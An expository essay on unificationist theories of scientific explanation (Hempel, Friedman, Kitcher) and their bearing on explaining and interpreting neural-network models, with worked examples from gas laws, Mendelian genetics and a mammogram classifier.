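# Explanation as unification, and its use for understanding machine-learning models

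## Explanation, understanding and neural networks: the background

Unificationism is the view in the philosophy of science that explaining means unifying, or accounting for many facts with few principles or patterns of reasoning. The standard example is Newton's mechanics, which covers falling stones, the tides and the orbits of the planets with one small set of laws. Unificationists hold that this reduction gives the mechanics its explanatory value. Michael Friedman gave the view its modern form in 1974, and Philip Kitcher developed it through the 1980s. Neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, have since become a new test case. People find their behaviour hard to explain even when they can inspect every number inside them.

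Friedman and Kitcher both started from an older account of explanation, Carl Hempel's, and from the ways in which it fails.

### Hempel's model

An explanation consists of an explanandum, the fact or regularity to be explained, and an explanans, the set of statements that explain it. For example, when a lump of sugar disappears in hot tea, the explanandum is its disappearance. The explanans is that someone put the lump into hot tea and that sugar dissolves in hot water, a generalisation so familiar that people leave it unstated.

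Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) chose the terms "explanans" and "explanandum" in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, though strictly they applied "explanandum" to the sentence that describes the fact to be explained. Their opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, whose column drops briefly before it rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the glass expands, giving the mercury more room, and the level falls. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does, and the level rises. The explanans contains particular conditions (the tube is glass, mercury partly fills it, the water is hot) and general laws (how glass and mercury expand, how poorly glass conducts heat). Together they entail the drop and then the rise.

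The deductive-nomological model comes from such cases ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"). To explain a fact is to derive it from true premises that include a law. Conditions C₁, …, Cₖ and laws L₁, …, Lᵣ together entail E, the description of the explanandum. Hempel and Oppenheim required that E follow deductively from the premises (the explanans), that the derivation fail without the laws, that the explanans be testable by experiment or observation, at least in principle, and that the explanans be true. They considered requiring strong evidence instead of truth, but then an account could be a correct explanation for a century and stop being one when contrary evidence turned up, whereas people would ordinarily say that it had never been correct.

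The model covers regularities as well as events. Galileo's law of free fall follows from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, together with the mass and radius of the earth, and that derivation explains Galileo's law. Unificationists care most about this kind of case, because the general theory can then be used in place of the narrower one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* sets out Hempel's view that a derivation gives understanding by showing that the event was to be expected, given the circumstances and the laws. Explanation and prediction therefore share one form, because the argument that explains an event afterwards would have predicted it beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim held everyday explanations to the same standard. If someone says a car overturned "because" a tyre blew out at speed, they classed the explanation as incomplete,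 since nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone. By this strict standard most everyday explanations are incomplete, though they can still point towards a fuller argument that further research might supply.

It was difficult from the start to say what counts as a law. In an example of Hempel's, every member of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 is bald. Membership of the board doesn't explain anyone's baldness, because the generalisation is true by accident. Banning references to particular people, places and things from fundamental laws rules out this example, but not every accidental generalisation. In *The First Decade (1948-57)*, the philosopher Wesley Salmon compares two statements: no gold sphere has a mass above 100,000 kilograms, and no sphere of enriched uranium does. Both are general and may well be true, but only the statement about uranium looks like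 a law. A few kilograms of enriched uranium reach critical mass, while nothing in physics prevents someone from making a gold sphere that large. Hempel never found a criterion for laws that satisfied him.

### The flagpole and the hexed salt

Even if we grant the notion of law, the model counts some arguments as explanations when they explain nothing. Suppose a flagpole of height h stands on level ground, with the sun at an angle θ above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow has length s = h / tan θ. With the sun at 30 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a shadow of about 17.3 metres, and the derivation seems to explain why the shadow is that long. But we can also rearrange the equation as h = s × tan θ and derive the pole's height from the length of the shadow, the angle of the sun and the same law about light. This derivation also meets all four requirements, but nobody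 believes that the pole is ten metres tall because its shadow is 17.3 metres long.

The asymmetry problem is the difficulty of saying why A explains B but B does not explain A, even though each can be derived from the other. In *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, Kitcher credits this challenge to Sylvain Bromberger, who raised it in the early 1960s.

Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, presents the puzzle of the hexed salt by comparing two arguments of the form "all F are G; x is F; so x is G". In the first, which Hempel approved, a crystal of rock salt turns a flame yellow because it is a sodium salt, and all sodium salts turn a flame yellow. In the second, which Salmon owes to Henry Kyburg, a sample of table salt dissolves in water because someone has cast a dissolving spell on it, and all table salt under a dissolving spell dissolves in water. Kyburg's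 generalisation is true, because all table salt dissolves, and his argument would be invalid without it, but the spell is irrelevant to the dissolving. Salmon adds a similar case, in which John Jones's avoidance of pregnancy over the past year is explained by his regular use of his wife's birth control pills.

A defender of the model might deny that a sentence about hexed salt can be a law. Salmon saw no more reason to doubt that it is a law than to doubt that the sentence about sodium is one, and the example of the gold spheres shows that the available tests of lawhood would help little.

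Philosophers disagree about how much of Hempel's account survives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two reactions. One is that derivation from laws is correct but incomplete as an account of explanation, and the other, more radical, is that Hempel misunderstood the point of explaining altogether. Friedman and Kitcher keep the derivation and add unification. Kitcher handles the salt example by comparing whole systems of arguments instead of judging each argument alone. Whether this also works for the flagpole example is a main point of disagreement with philosophers who think that explanations must cite causes.

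### Explaining, explaining well, and understanding

Hempel came close to giving a single answer to three questions: what makes something an explanation, what makes one explanation better than another, and what it is for a person to understand. On his account, the derivation is the explanation, and whoever has it knows why the event was to be expected and so understands. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) treats these questions separately.

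Erasmus and colleagues give the example of a steel bearing that moves across a flat table when someone brings a magnet near. A short explanation cites the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals. A long one cites the starting distance, the friction of the surface, the laws that determine the force on the bearing and the laws of motion. The long version is harder to follow, but Erasmus and colleagues count it as equally an explanation because it still deduces the movement from laws. Complexity can make an explanation worse, or too hard for someone to understand, but it remains an explanation. They treat irrelevance similarly. If someone adds remarks about hexing to a sound explanation of why salt dissolves, the result is a worse explanation, but still an explanation. Kyburg's own argument is a harder case, because its only generalisation is the sentence about hexed salt, and Salmon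 refused to call it a genuine explanation.

Strevens (2024) argues in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* that understanding requires a person to grasp a correct explanation, not just have one. Roughly, someone grasps a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. A student who could recite the derivation about the thermometer word for word, but could not pick out a poor conductor of heat on a laboratory bench, would have the explanation but lack much of the understanding.

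Unification could bear on any of these questions, and the claims differ in strength. A strict unificationist says that a derivation that unifies nothing is not an explanation. A more cautious one might say only that unity makes a good explanation better. A third position is that people understand more of the world when they have fewer separate things to accept, which leaves open what an explanation is. Evidence for this claim about understanding gives little support to the strict one. The difference is easy to see with neural networks, because a complete derivation of every output is available and hardly anyone feels they understand more for having it.

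### Inside a neural network

A neural network takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. For an image, the inputs might be the brightness of each pixel, and the outputs a score for each possible label. In between, the numbers pass through layers of nodes. Each node multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. So a node with inputs x₁, …, xₙ computes f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b) and sends the result to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which here include the constants b.

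Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, describes supervised learning, the most common textbook kind of training. Developers collect examples with known answers, such as animal photographs labeled with the correct names. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. Training lowers the loss, usually by some version of gradient descent, which computes for each weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The rule is w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η sets the step size.

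A network with one weight, w, and output w × x illustrates the rule. Suppose the training example pairs the input 2 with the correct answer 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, the error is −4, and the loss, which is the squared error, is 16. The slope of the loss at w = 1 is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. With η at 0.1, the weight moves from 1 to 2.6, the output becomes 5.2, and the loss falls to 0.64. Further steps bring the weight close to 3. Training a large network repeats this for millions or billions of weights over many examples, and nobody chooses the final values by hand. Developers then test the network on examples held back from training, and they say that it generalises if it does well on them.

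Erasmus and colleagues discuss a neural network of moderate size, with 18 layers, that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to sort mammograms into four categories of breast density. The researchers trained it on 41,479 mammograms, and it matched the experts' category for 77% of 8,977 others. Suppose it labels one image "dense". Someone with complete access to the network can feed in the pixel values, carry out every multiplication and addition, and find that "dense" gets the highest score. Erasmus and colleagues hold that listing all this gives a deductive-nomological explanation of the label, in which statements about how the weights produce the output serve as laws.

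The weights fit that role poorly. They belong to one particular object, and Hempel and Oppenheim did not allow fundamental laws to refer to particular objects. They did allow derived laws to do so, such as Galileo's, but a derived law has to follow from something more general, which a list of weights does not provide.

A list of the network's roughly eleven million weights does not by itself tell anyone why the image was labelled "dense". A radiologist may want to know whether the label came from the tissue or from a stray mark left by the scanner, and what change to the image would have produced a different label. Räz treats this last kind of question as contrastive, meaning that it concerns why the network gave one output rather than another. One could use the weights to work out the answers, by running the network on altered images, but one could not read the answers directly from the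 weights. What any one weight contributes depends on the weights around it and on the image, and the arithmetic has the same form whether the label is right or wrong.

Räz's working definition of interpretability is the problem of understanding the properties of machine-learning models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on data. A surrogate model is a simpler model that researchers fit to imitate a network's outputs and then use to explain them. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the network computes. A surrogate might reproduce the network's label for every mammogram in a test set but arrive at those labels through a different computation. It would then predict the network's outputs well but be an unfaithful explanation of them.

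### What there is to unify

Explanations in machine learning can have different targets. Räz distinguishes requests to explain a particular output, attempts to match the inner parts of a model with concepts that people recognise, and theoretical work on general phenomena, such as why trained models generalise. A unificationist might therefore look for a few principles that cover the outputs of one network, the structure inside a trained network, or the behaviour of many networks.

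An explanation might unify a network's outputs, its internal workings, or patterns across many networks, and success with one need not carry over to another. Imagine a network that gives the correct sum for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. All 10,000 of its outputs follow from a single rule, addition. Inside, the network might use one procedure for every pair, or something closer to a table with 10,000 separate entries, and we could not tell which from the outputs alone. Someone might also discover a law relating network size to error rate that holds across thousands of networks, including this one, without knowing how this one adds.

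## Friedman: understanding as fewer independent facts

Hempel gave a precise account of explanation but said little about why explanations help people understand the world. Friedman (1974) tried to explain this in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*. He focused on regularities, such as water turning to steam when heated, because he thought the physical sciences rarely explain single events.

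Hempel's own answer, that a derivation shows the event was to be expected, works badly for regularities, which don't happen at a particular time and so can't surprise anyone. It doesn't work well for events either. A falling barometer gives us good reason to expect a storm, but it doesn't help us understand the storm.

Friedman rejected the view that explanations relate strange things to familiar ones, as when physicists picture gas molecules as tiny billiard balls. He replied that most people are familiar with refrigerators but have no idea why they work. Physics also often explains familiar things by much stranger ones, as when it uses electromagnetic waves to explain the everyday bending of light. He was more sympathetic to Stephen Toulmin's view that scientists in each period treat some phenomena as natural and explain the rest by relating them to those. But on that view the same theory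 might explain phenomena for one generation and not for the next, and Friedman wanted a sense of "understanding" in which Newton, Maxwell, Einstein and Bohr all provided it.

### Counting the gas laws

Friedman's main example is the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a collection of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. It covers three regularities. The pressure of a gas times its volume is proportional to its temperature (the Boyle–Charles law). Gases diffuse at rates inversely proportional to the square root of their molecular mass (Graham's law), so hydrogen diffuses four times as fast as oxygen, whose molecules are sixteen times as heavy. Gases also have characteristic specific heats, the amounts of heat needed to warm a given quantity by one degree.

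For Friedman, the essence of scientific explanation is reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept as brute. If physicists could derive only the Boyle–Charles law from the mechanics of molecules, he holds, this would add nothing to our understanding, because we would have exchanged one brute fact for another. But the same mechanics also yields Graham's law and, within limits, the specific heats, so one brute fact, that molecules obey the laws of mechanics, replaces three. Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's law of falling bodies also follow from mechanics, and if we include them, the count drops from five to one.

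The count depends on which premises we include. Roche and Sober (2017), in *Explanation = unification?*, point out that such derivations may need bridge laws, which connect the vocabulary of one theory with that of another. If we replaced two laws with mechanics but needed a separate bridge law for each, we would have three independent premises instead of two. The kinetic theory probably avoids this problem because all three derivations can share its main bridge law, which equates temperature with the average energy of the molecules' motion. Two premises, mechanics and this bridge law, then replace three laws.

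Friedman calls this kind of understanding global because it belongs to our whole picture of nature. Philosophers who look only at the explanans, the explanandum and the relation between them end up searching for a special quality in the explanans, such as familiarity. On Friedman's account, the explanans can be as strange as quantum mechanics, as long as it reduces the total number of independent facts.

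### The definition

It is hard to say what counts as one law. If we join the Boyle–Charles law, Graham's law, Galileo's law and Kepler's laws with "and", we get a single sentence that entails them all without explaining any of them. Hempel and Oppenheim had met this problem too, since one can derive Kepler's laws from their conjunction with Boyle's law. They admitted in a footnote that they had no general way to exclude such cases.

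We can't count the long sentence as four laws just because it is logically equivalent to a set of four, since every sentence is equivalent to sets of any size. If P follows from S, for example, then S is equivalent to the pair {P, if P then S}.

Friedman therefore counts only sentences that people can have separate grounds for accepting. S is acceptable independently of Q if, roughly, there are sufficient grounds for accepting S that are not also sufficient grounds for accepting Q. If our only reason to believe "if P then S" is that it follows from S, the pair doesn't show that S is two laws. Friedman admits he has nothing "very illuminating to say" about the notion, but he gives two conditions that it should meet. If S entails Q, then S is not acceptable independently of Q. If S is acceptable independently of P, and Q entails P, then S is acceptable independently of Q.

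Let K be the set of laws that the scientific community accepts at a given time, together with all the laws that follow from them. The remaining definitions build on one another:

- A partition of a sentence S is a set of sentences that is logically equivalent to S and whose members are each acceptable independently of S.
- A sentence is K-atomic if it has no partition. Roughly, it is a single law.
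- A K-partition of a set of sentences Δ is a set of K-atomic sentences that is logically equivalent to Δ. Friedman assumes that every set has one.
- The K-cardinality of Δ, or K-card(Δ), is the size of its smallest K-partition.
- S reduces Δ if K-card(Δ ∪ {S}) < K-card(Δ), that is, if adding S to the set lowers the count.

con_K(S) is the set of independently acceptable consequences of S. On Friedman's first definition, S₁ explains S₂ if and only if S₂ belongs to con_K(S₁) and S₁ reduces con_K(S₁).

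Roche and Sober illustrate this with three abstract laws, for which we can substitute the gas laws. Let B be the Boyle–Charles law, G Graham's law and M the mechanics of molecules, and suppose that all three are K-atomic. Roche and Sober read "sufficient grounds" as evidence that raises a sentence's probability above some threshold, such as 0.9. Pressure measurements might raise the probability of B to 0.95 while leaving G and M below 0.9, and diffusion experiments might likewise raise only G above the threshold. B and G are then acceptable independently of each other and of M. Later evidence makes M acceptable too.

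Suppose that B and G are the only members of con_K(M). The set's K-cardinality is 2. If we add M, the set becomes {B, G, M}, which is logically equivalent to {M} because M entails the other two, so the K-cardinality drops to 1. M therefore reduces con_K(M) and explains both B and G. The conjunction B & G isn't K-atomic, because {B, G} is a partition of it. Adding the conjunction to {B, G} therefore leaves the K-cardinality at 2, so it neither reduces the set nor explains B and G. The definition gives the right result in the kind of case that Hempel and Oppenheim could not resolve.

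Friedman then worried that his definition was too strict. Even if M explains B, M conjoined with an unrelated law would not, because the extra law stops the conjunction from reducing its consequences. Like Erasmus and colleagues, he didn't think an irrelevant addition should destroy an explanation. So he revised the definition: S₁ explains S₂ if and only if S₁ has a partition containing some sentence Sᵢ such that S₂ belongs to con_K(Sᵢ) and Sᵢ reduces con_K(Sᵢ).

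Kitcher noticed that this revision accidentally prevents K-atomic sentences from explaining anything, because they have no partitions and the revised definition requires one (reported in Mulnix, 2011, *Explanatory Unification and Scientific Understanding*). Taken literally, the definition implies that M alone explains nothing, while M together with an irrelevant law explains B. We could fix this by counting every sentence as a trivial partition of itself.

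### Laws that explain only in combination

Kitcher's main objection, from his 1976 paper *Explanation, Conjunction, and Unification*, is harder to answer. On the original definition, only K-atomic sentences can explain. Suppose S has a partition {S₁, S₂}. Both members follow from S and are acceptable independently of it, so both are in con_K(S). Together they are equivalent to S, so adding S can't lower the count.

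But scientists often explain things by combining laws. When a gas in an insulated cylinder expands and pushes back a piston, the energy for the push comes from the gas, so the gas cools. This follows from the first law of thermodynamics, which applies the conservation of energy to heat and work. The Boyle–Charles law relates the gas's pressure, volume and temperature. With the usual assumptions about an ideal gas, the two laws imply the law of adiabatic expansion, that P × V^γ stays constant, where γ is about 1.4 for air. If air doubles in volume this way, its pressure falls to about 38% of its original value, compared with 50% if the temperature had stayed the same.

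This looks like a good explanation, but physicists have separate evidence for the two laws, so their conjunction isn't K-atomic and the definition excludes the explanation. The revised definition doesn't help, because neither law entails the result by itself. Mulnix reports that Kitcher had a second group of counterexamples, in which scientists explain the behaviour of a complex system with laws from different theories.

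Roche and Sober accept that Kitcher refuted Friedman's definition, but they think a different notion of entailment would rescue his idea. X relevantly entails Y if X entails Y and no non-logical term in X is idle. A term is idle if we could replace it with any other term of the same grammatical type and still derive Y. "F and G" entails F, for instance, but not relevantly, because G is idle. For X to explain Y, Roche and Sober require that X relevantly entail Y and that X reduce the set of independently acceptable sentences that X relevantly entails.

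The Boyle–Charles law and the first law of thermodynamics no longer count as relevant consequences of their conjunction, because deriving either one from it makes no use of the other. The remaining relevant consequences are the results that need both laws. If at least three of these results are independently acceptable, the two laws replace three or more results and explain each of them. A conjunction still never explains its own conjuncts.

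Roche and Sober connect their repair with the hexed-salt example, but their test would not detect the flaw in Kyburg's argument as it stands. If we replace "hexed" in the generalisation but leave it in the description of the sample, the conclusion no longer follows, so the word is not idle.

The repair also implies that the same derivation would explain nothing if the two laws jointly yielded only the law of adiabatic expansion, because two laws would then be replacing one. Friedman could accept this, since he already says the same about the Boyle–Charles law and the kinetic theory. But someone who thinks the two laws explain why the pressure drops to 38% won't expect that to depend on what else the laws entail. Kitcher's example refutes the definition, and this consequence of the repair leaves a doubt about the idea behind it.

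### Facts that depend on the evidence

Roche and Sober's own, more serious objection concerns independent acceptability. Two physicists might accept the same laws on different evidence. The first has pressure measurements that support B, diffusion experiments that support G, and separate evidence for M. The second has only the evidence for M, and accepts B and G because they follow from it. Both can write down the same derivation of B from M, but M explains B only for the first physicist. For the second, neither B nor G is acceptable independently of M, so con_K(M) is empty and M explains nothing.

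This seems wrong. It would mean that a theory that entails an untested regularity starts to explain it only after the first successful experiment. Evidence affects whether we are justified in believing that M explains B, but it shouldn't affect whether M does explain B. Friedman speaks of what the scientific community accepts, which rules out some differences between individuals. But as Roche and Sober reply, a community's evidence also depends on which experiments its members happened to run, and its members may not all have the same evidence. Making explanation depend on evidence is a large concession for Friedman, who wanted his account to be objective.

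Friedman could instead appeal to possible evidence, so that S is acceptable independently of Q if some evidence could make S acceptable without making Q acceptable. Roche and Sober prove that this holds whenever S doesn't entail Q, which defeats Friedman's purpose in introducing the notion. We can split "all gases obey the Boyle–Charles law" into one sentence about gases below 300 kelvin and another about all other gases. Neither entails the whole law, so each is acceptable independently of it, and the law isn't K-atomic. We can split every law this way, so under this definition no law explains anything.

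Salmon (1990) had doubted whether there are any K-atomic statements even if we consider only the evidence scientists actually have. For example, the motions of the planets support Newton's law of gravitation for pairs of very large bodies, falling apples support it for a large body and a small one, and Cavendish's torsion balance, which measures the attraction between lead balls, supports it for pairs of small ones. The law therefore seems to have a partition with three members.

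Friedman answered this kind of worry in correspondence with Salmon, which Roche and Sober quote. He wrote that we usually accept the parts of a generalisation only because they follow from the whole, and that where we have tested the parts directly, the generalisation merely summarises what we already know. But then Newton's law of gravitation would be a mere summary, even though it is one of the best examples of a unifying law.

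I think this damages Friedman's basic idea as well as his formalism, because he used independent acceptability to tell a real law from four laws joined with "and". Without it, we don't know what it means for the number of facts to fall. A unificationist can still look for another measure, but it can't depend on who has done which experiment.

### Whether fewer brute facts mean more understanding

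Even if someone solved the counting problem, it would still be unclear why a smaller count should mean better understanding. The philosopher Eric Barnes raised this doubt in 1992, in an argument Mulnix quotes at length. Barnes takes Friedman to hold that deriving a fact never makes it less mysterious, because the premises are mysterious themselves. But if that is true, the three gas laws are just as mysterious after we derive them from the mechanics of molecules, and the mechanics is a fourth mystery. The number of mysteries falls only if derived facts stop being mysteries, which Friedman seemed to deny.

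Mulnix replies that Friedman never required the explanans to be free of mystery. She adds that Barnes is concerned with deriving events, while Friedman was trying to show how laws explain other laws. Even if Barnes is right that we understand events through their causes, we might still understand laws through unification. In an example she borrows from Salmon, a helium balloon drifts forward in an aeroplane cabin as the plane accelerates for take-off. A physicist can explain this by the air molecules, which create higher pressure at the back of the cabin, or by Einstein's principle of equivalence, on which the acceleration acts like gravity and the balloon "rises" against it. Salmon regarded both explanations as correct.

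The distinction between laws and events doesn't answer Barnes's point, since one can equally ask why a derived law is less mysterious than an underived one. Friedman's own text offers a better reply. He says that a single derivation replaces one brute fact with another, so the derived fact does stop being brute, but a new brute fact takes its place. Three derivations from the same premise remove three brute facts and add only one, so Friedman's counting is consistent. Barnes can still ask the narrower question of why a fact that is no longer brute should also be better understood, and Friedman mostly takes the answer for granted.

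Shaffer (2020), in *Unification and the Myth of Purely Reductive Understanding*, pursues that question with an old regress argument. If we can understand something only by relating it to something we already understand, then every fact that explains another needs its own explanation, and nothing is ever explained unless some facts explain themselves. Friedman had considered a version of this argument, on which science only replaces one puzzling phenomenon with another. He answered that the new phenomenon is more comprehensive, so fewer puzzles remain. Shaffer thinks this answer ignores the regress instead of stopping it. He agrees that whatever does the explaining needn't be familiar, but says that we must still understand it, and a short list of principles might be unintelligible.

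He gives three examples. Someone might attribute everything to a small set of inscrutable causes. String theory might reduce the number of basic principles in physics but use harder concepts than the theories it unifies. And we could derive every fact we accept, along with its negation, from a few inconsistent axioms.

The example of inconsistent axioms is the weakest against Friedman, because a contradiction has probability zero, so on Roche and Sober's reading no evidence could make it acceptable. Shaffer objects that nobody has the computing power to check large systems of belief for consistency, let alone to compare all the possible ones and choose the simplest. But Friedman doesn't require this, because he defines when one accepted law explains another and gives no rule for choosing among whole systems of belief.

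Inscrutable causes are more of a problem. Some theories that posit them fail Friedman's test, because "a hidden power wills it" entails Graham's law only if we add that the power wills Graham's law, and we need another such premise for every other law. But we can imagine a theory whose few premises entail all the laws and whose terms nobody understands. Someone could derive the laws by manipulating symbols and still understand nothing about gases. So reducing the number of brute facts isn't enough for understanding. As Strevens argued, a person also has to grasp the explanation.

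That requirement need not restart the regress. Physicists can understand the claims of quantum mechanics about electrons without knowing why they are true, and Shaffer himself distinguishes understanding what a theory means from reducing many facts to few. If people need to understand the explanans only in the first sense, the chain of explanations can end in a law that they understand but cannot explain. Friedman is then right that brute facts can explain, though he needs to add that the people who use them must understand what they mean.

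Kitcher raised a different objection in the same 1976 paper, in a passage Mulnix quotes. If we count the laws in Newtonian mechanics in the ordinary way, the explanations use almost as many laws as they explain, because each derivation needs laws about the forces, masses and starting velocities in the system concerned, as well as Newton's three laws of motion. Kitcher was struck that physicists use the laws of motion over and over, always supplemented by laws of the same few types. In *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), he still thought Friedman's motivating idea was roughly correct, but he proposed counting types of brute fact, and the patterns of derivation that scientists reuse, instead of individual laws.

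## Kitcher: explaining by reusing a few patterns of argument

In *Explanatory Unification*, Kitcher (1981) took up a view that Hempel and other logical empiricists had sometimes suggested but never officially adopted, and he worked it out in detail in a longer essay in 1989. He keeps Hempel's idea that to explain something is to derive it. Hempel thought of an argument as premises and a conclusion, but Kitcher also includes the steps between them, because two arguments about quite different things can go through the same steps.

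Counting patterns also answers his earlier complaint that Newtonian explanations use almost as many laws as they explain. Deriving the orbit of Venus after that of Mars requires new premises but reuses the same pattern of argument, so the number of patterns stays the same.

Kitcher found another reason to stop counting laws in genetics. Between 1910 and 1953, the main period of classical genetics, geneticists published almost no laws about how all genes pass from parents to offspring. They had Mendel's two rules, but they mostly studied cases where those rules were false or didn't apply. Someone looking for laws would find a long list of particular claims about fruit flies, maize and bread mould. Yet geneticists kept using the same kind of reasoning to work out what mix of traits to expect in a family of organisms.

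Kitcher also draws on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who observed that physics students can often recite the equations in a chapter and still fail the end-of-chapter exercises. Kitcher thinks these students have learned the statements but not the patterns of argument that go with them, and he counts those patterns as part of the theory.

### What a pattern consists of

Consider the sentence "Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anaemia". An allele is one version of a gene, and an organism is homozygous for it if it carries two copies. If we put dummy letters in place of the specific terms, we get "Organisms homozygous for A develop P". Kitcher's definitions start from this step:

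- A schematic sentence is a sentence in which dummy letters replace some of the non-logical terms.
- Filling instructions state what may replace each dummy letter. Here A takes the name of an allele, and P the name of a trait.
- A schematic argument is a sequence of schematic sentences.
- A classification records which sentences in the sequence are premises, which follow from which, and by what rules.
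- An argument pattern is a schematic argument together with its filling instructions and its classification.

A derivation is an instance of a pattern if it has the same number of steps, each of its sentences is obtained from the matching schematic sentence by following the filling instructions, and each sentence plays the role the classification assigns it.

### The same pattern twice

Kitcher's first full example is a pattern he names Mendel. In the organisms it covers, each individual has two alleles of a gene and passes one of them to each offspring. The pattern has six sentences:

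1. There are two alleles, A and a, and A is dominant.
2. Individuals with AA or Aa have trait P, and individuals with aa have trait P′.
3. The individuals in the family tree have the genotypes (pairs of alleles) G₁, G₂, …, Gₙ.
4. Each of an individual's two alleles has a probability of ½ of passing to any given offspring.
5. The expected distribution of genotypes among the offspring of a given cross is D.
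6. The expected distribution of traits among those offspring is E.

Names of alleles replace A and a, names of traits replace P and P′, pairs of alleles replace the Gs, and lists of relative frequencies replace D and E. Sentence 4 has no blanks, so it is the same in every instance. According to the classification, sentences 1 to 4 are premises, sentence 5 follows from 3 and 4 by the rules of probability, and sentence 6 follows from 5 and 2. Whoever uses the pattern must also check that the genotypes in sentence 3 fit the traits the individuals actually have.

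Suppose a gardener crosses two red-flowered pea plants, and a quarter of the offspring are expected to have white flowers. To explain this, let A be the allele for red flowers and a the allele for white, and let both parents be Aa. The check succeeds because, by sentence 2, Aa plants have red flowers. By sentence 4, each parent passes on A with probability ½ and a with probability ½. If the parents' contributions are independent, which the pattern doesn't state, the offspring are AA with probability ½ × ½ = ¼ and aa with probability ¼. They can be Aa in two ways, with A from either parent, so that probability is ¼ + ¼ = ½. These three probabilities are D. By sentence 2, the AA and Aa plants, ¾ of the total, have red flowers and the remaining ¼ have white, so the expected ratio of red to white, E, is 3:1.

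Another example is a cross between a Bb plant and a bb plant, where B is an allele for round seeds and b is an allele for wrinkled ones. The Bb parent passes on B or b with equal probability, and the bb parent can only pass on b. Half the offspring should therefore be Bb, with round seeds, and half bb, with wrinkled ones. The trait, the alleles and the ratio have changed, but the form of the premises, the ½ in sentence 4 and the order of the inferences are the same. This is what Kitcher means by using the same pattern again.

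The pattern doesn't fit every trait. When red snapdragons cross with white ones, the offspring are pink, so Aa plants differ from AA plants and sentence 2 is false of them. Kitcher traces how geneticists loosened the pattern to cover such cases. They first allowed for traits that depend on several genes, each with any number of alleles. Then Thomas Hunt Morgan's group found that genes on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together, and geneticists replaced the rule that different genes pass independently with a blank, to be filled by a probability between 0.5 and 1 for each pair. After 1953, molecular biologists could begin to derive sentence 2 itself from the DNA sequence of the alleles and the way cells use it. Kitcher calls this explanation extension, in which a premise of the old argument becomes the conclusion of a new one. When he wrote, sickle-cell anaemia was among the few traits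 for which biologists could come close to the whole derivation. Over the same period, geneticists gave up the general laws about genes one by one, and Kitcher concludes that the generality of a science may lie in its patterns instead of its laws.

Both derivations above conclude with an expected result. If the gardener grows 100 plants from the first cross and 71 have red flowers, the pattern explains why she should have expected about 75. To explain why there were 71, she would have to trace which pollen and egg cells fused. Kitcher insists on this because he accepts only deductive arguments as explanations, partly to avoid having to compare the unifying power of arguments that make their conclusions merely probable. He applies the rule even to events that physics treats as random. If each electron in a beam has a 10% chance of passing through a barrier, quantum mechanics explains why the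 chance is 10%, but in his view nothing explains why one electron got through and another didn't. Salmon thought we could explain such events, even the improbable ones.

### Ranking whole sets of arguments

Kitcher judges an explanation as part of a set of arguments, whereas Hempel could judge it by itself. Let K be the set of statements that the scientific community accepts. A systematisation of K is any set of arguments that derive some members of K from others. It is acceptable if every step is valid and every premise belongs to K. The explanatory store, E(K), is the acceptable systematisation that unifies K best. An argument is an acceptable explanation, for people who believe K, if it belongs to E(K).

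We assess how well a systematisation unifies by looking for the patterns that generate its arguments. Kitcher also requires completeness, which means that anyone who uses a pattern must accept all its instances whose premises they accept. If an astronomer uses a pattern to explain the path of Mars and admits that the same pattern yields the path of Venus, they must also accept that it explains the path of Venus.

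For Kitcher, a set of patterns unifies better the more conclusions it yields, the fewer patterns it contains, and the more stringent those patterns are. A pattern is more stringent if its instances have to meet stricter conditions. Without the demand for stringency, unification would be easy. Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, recalls Kitcher's example of the Aristotelian syllogism "All F are G; x is F; so x is G". Any predicates can replace F and G, so the pattern fits arguments about salt, planets and school boards, but we learn nothing from their shared form about what salt and planets have in common. At the other extreme, a pattern without any blanks has only one instance and unifies nothing.

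Newtonian mechanics does well on all three standards. Prasetya describes its patterns as containing the laws of motion and gravitation, with blanks that can be filled only with masses, positions, velocities and forces. Physicists can use these few patterns to derive the orbits of the planets, the paths of projectiles and the tides.

The standards can also conflict, as an example based on Kitcher's account of genetics shows. Sentence 4 is false of some alleles because they reach more than half of an organism's offspring, an effect called meiotic drive. A geneticist could keep the Mendelian pattern with its ½ and add a second pattern for meiotic drive, with a blank that takes any probability except ½. Or she could use a single pattern with a blank that takes any probability. Both choices yield the same conclusions, but the first makes the patterns more stringent at the expense of adding one.

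Kitcher's formal test ranks one set above another only if that set does at least as well by every standard and better by at least one, so the test doesn't decide between these two. He hopes that whenever two sets have different merits, a third will combine those merits, but says he doesn't know whether this is true. He also admits that for some bodies of belief there may be no fact about how to weigh the three standards, and therefore no fact about what belongs in the explanatory store.

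This is a smaller problem than Friedman's problem with independent acceptability, which threatened every law. Kitcher's ranking fails only when the candidates are closely matched, and he expects the standard puzzles about irrelevance to involve clear cases. But close cases also occur in real science. In his own modern version of the genetic pattern, Kitcher uses the single blank for any probability, and we can't tell from his three standards why that is the better choice.

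### Why the spell explains nothing

Kyburg's argument about hexed salt is one of the clear cases. Chemists derive the dissolving of salt from the molecular structure of salt and water and from the way bonds form and break. Their pattern covers all table salt, whether or not a magician has cast a spell on it. Including the argument from the spell in the explanatory store makes the systematisation worse. If we replace the chemists' pattern with the spell, we can no longer derive the dissolving of ordinary salt, so we have fewer conclusions. If we keep both patterns, we use an extra pattern without deriving anything new.

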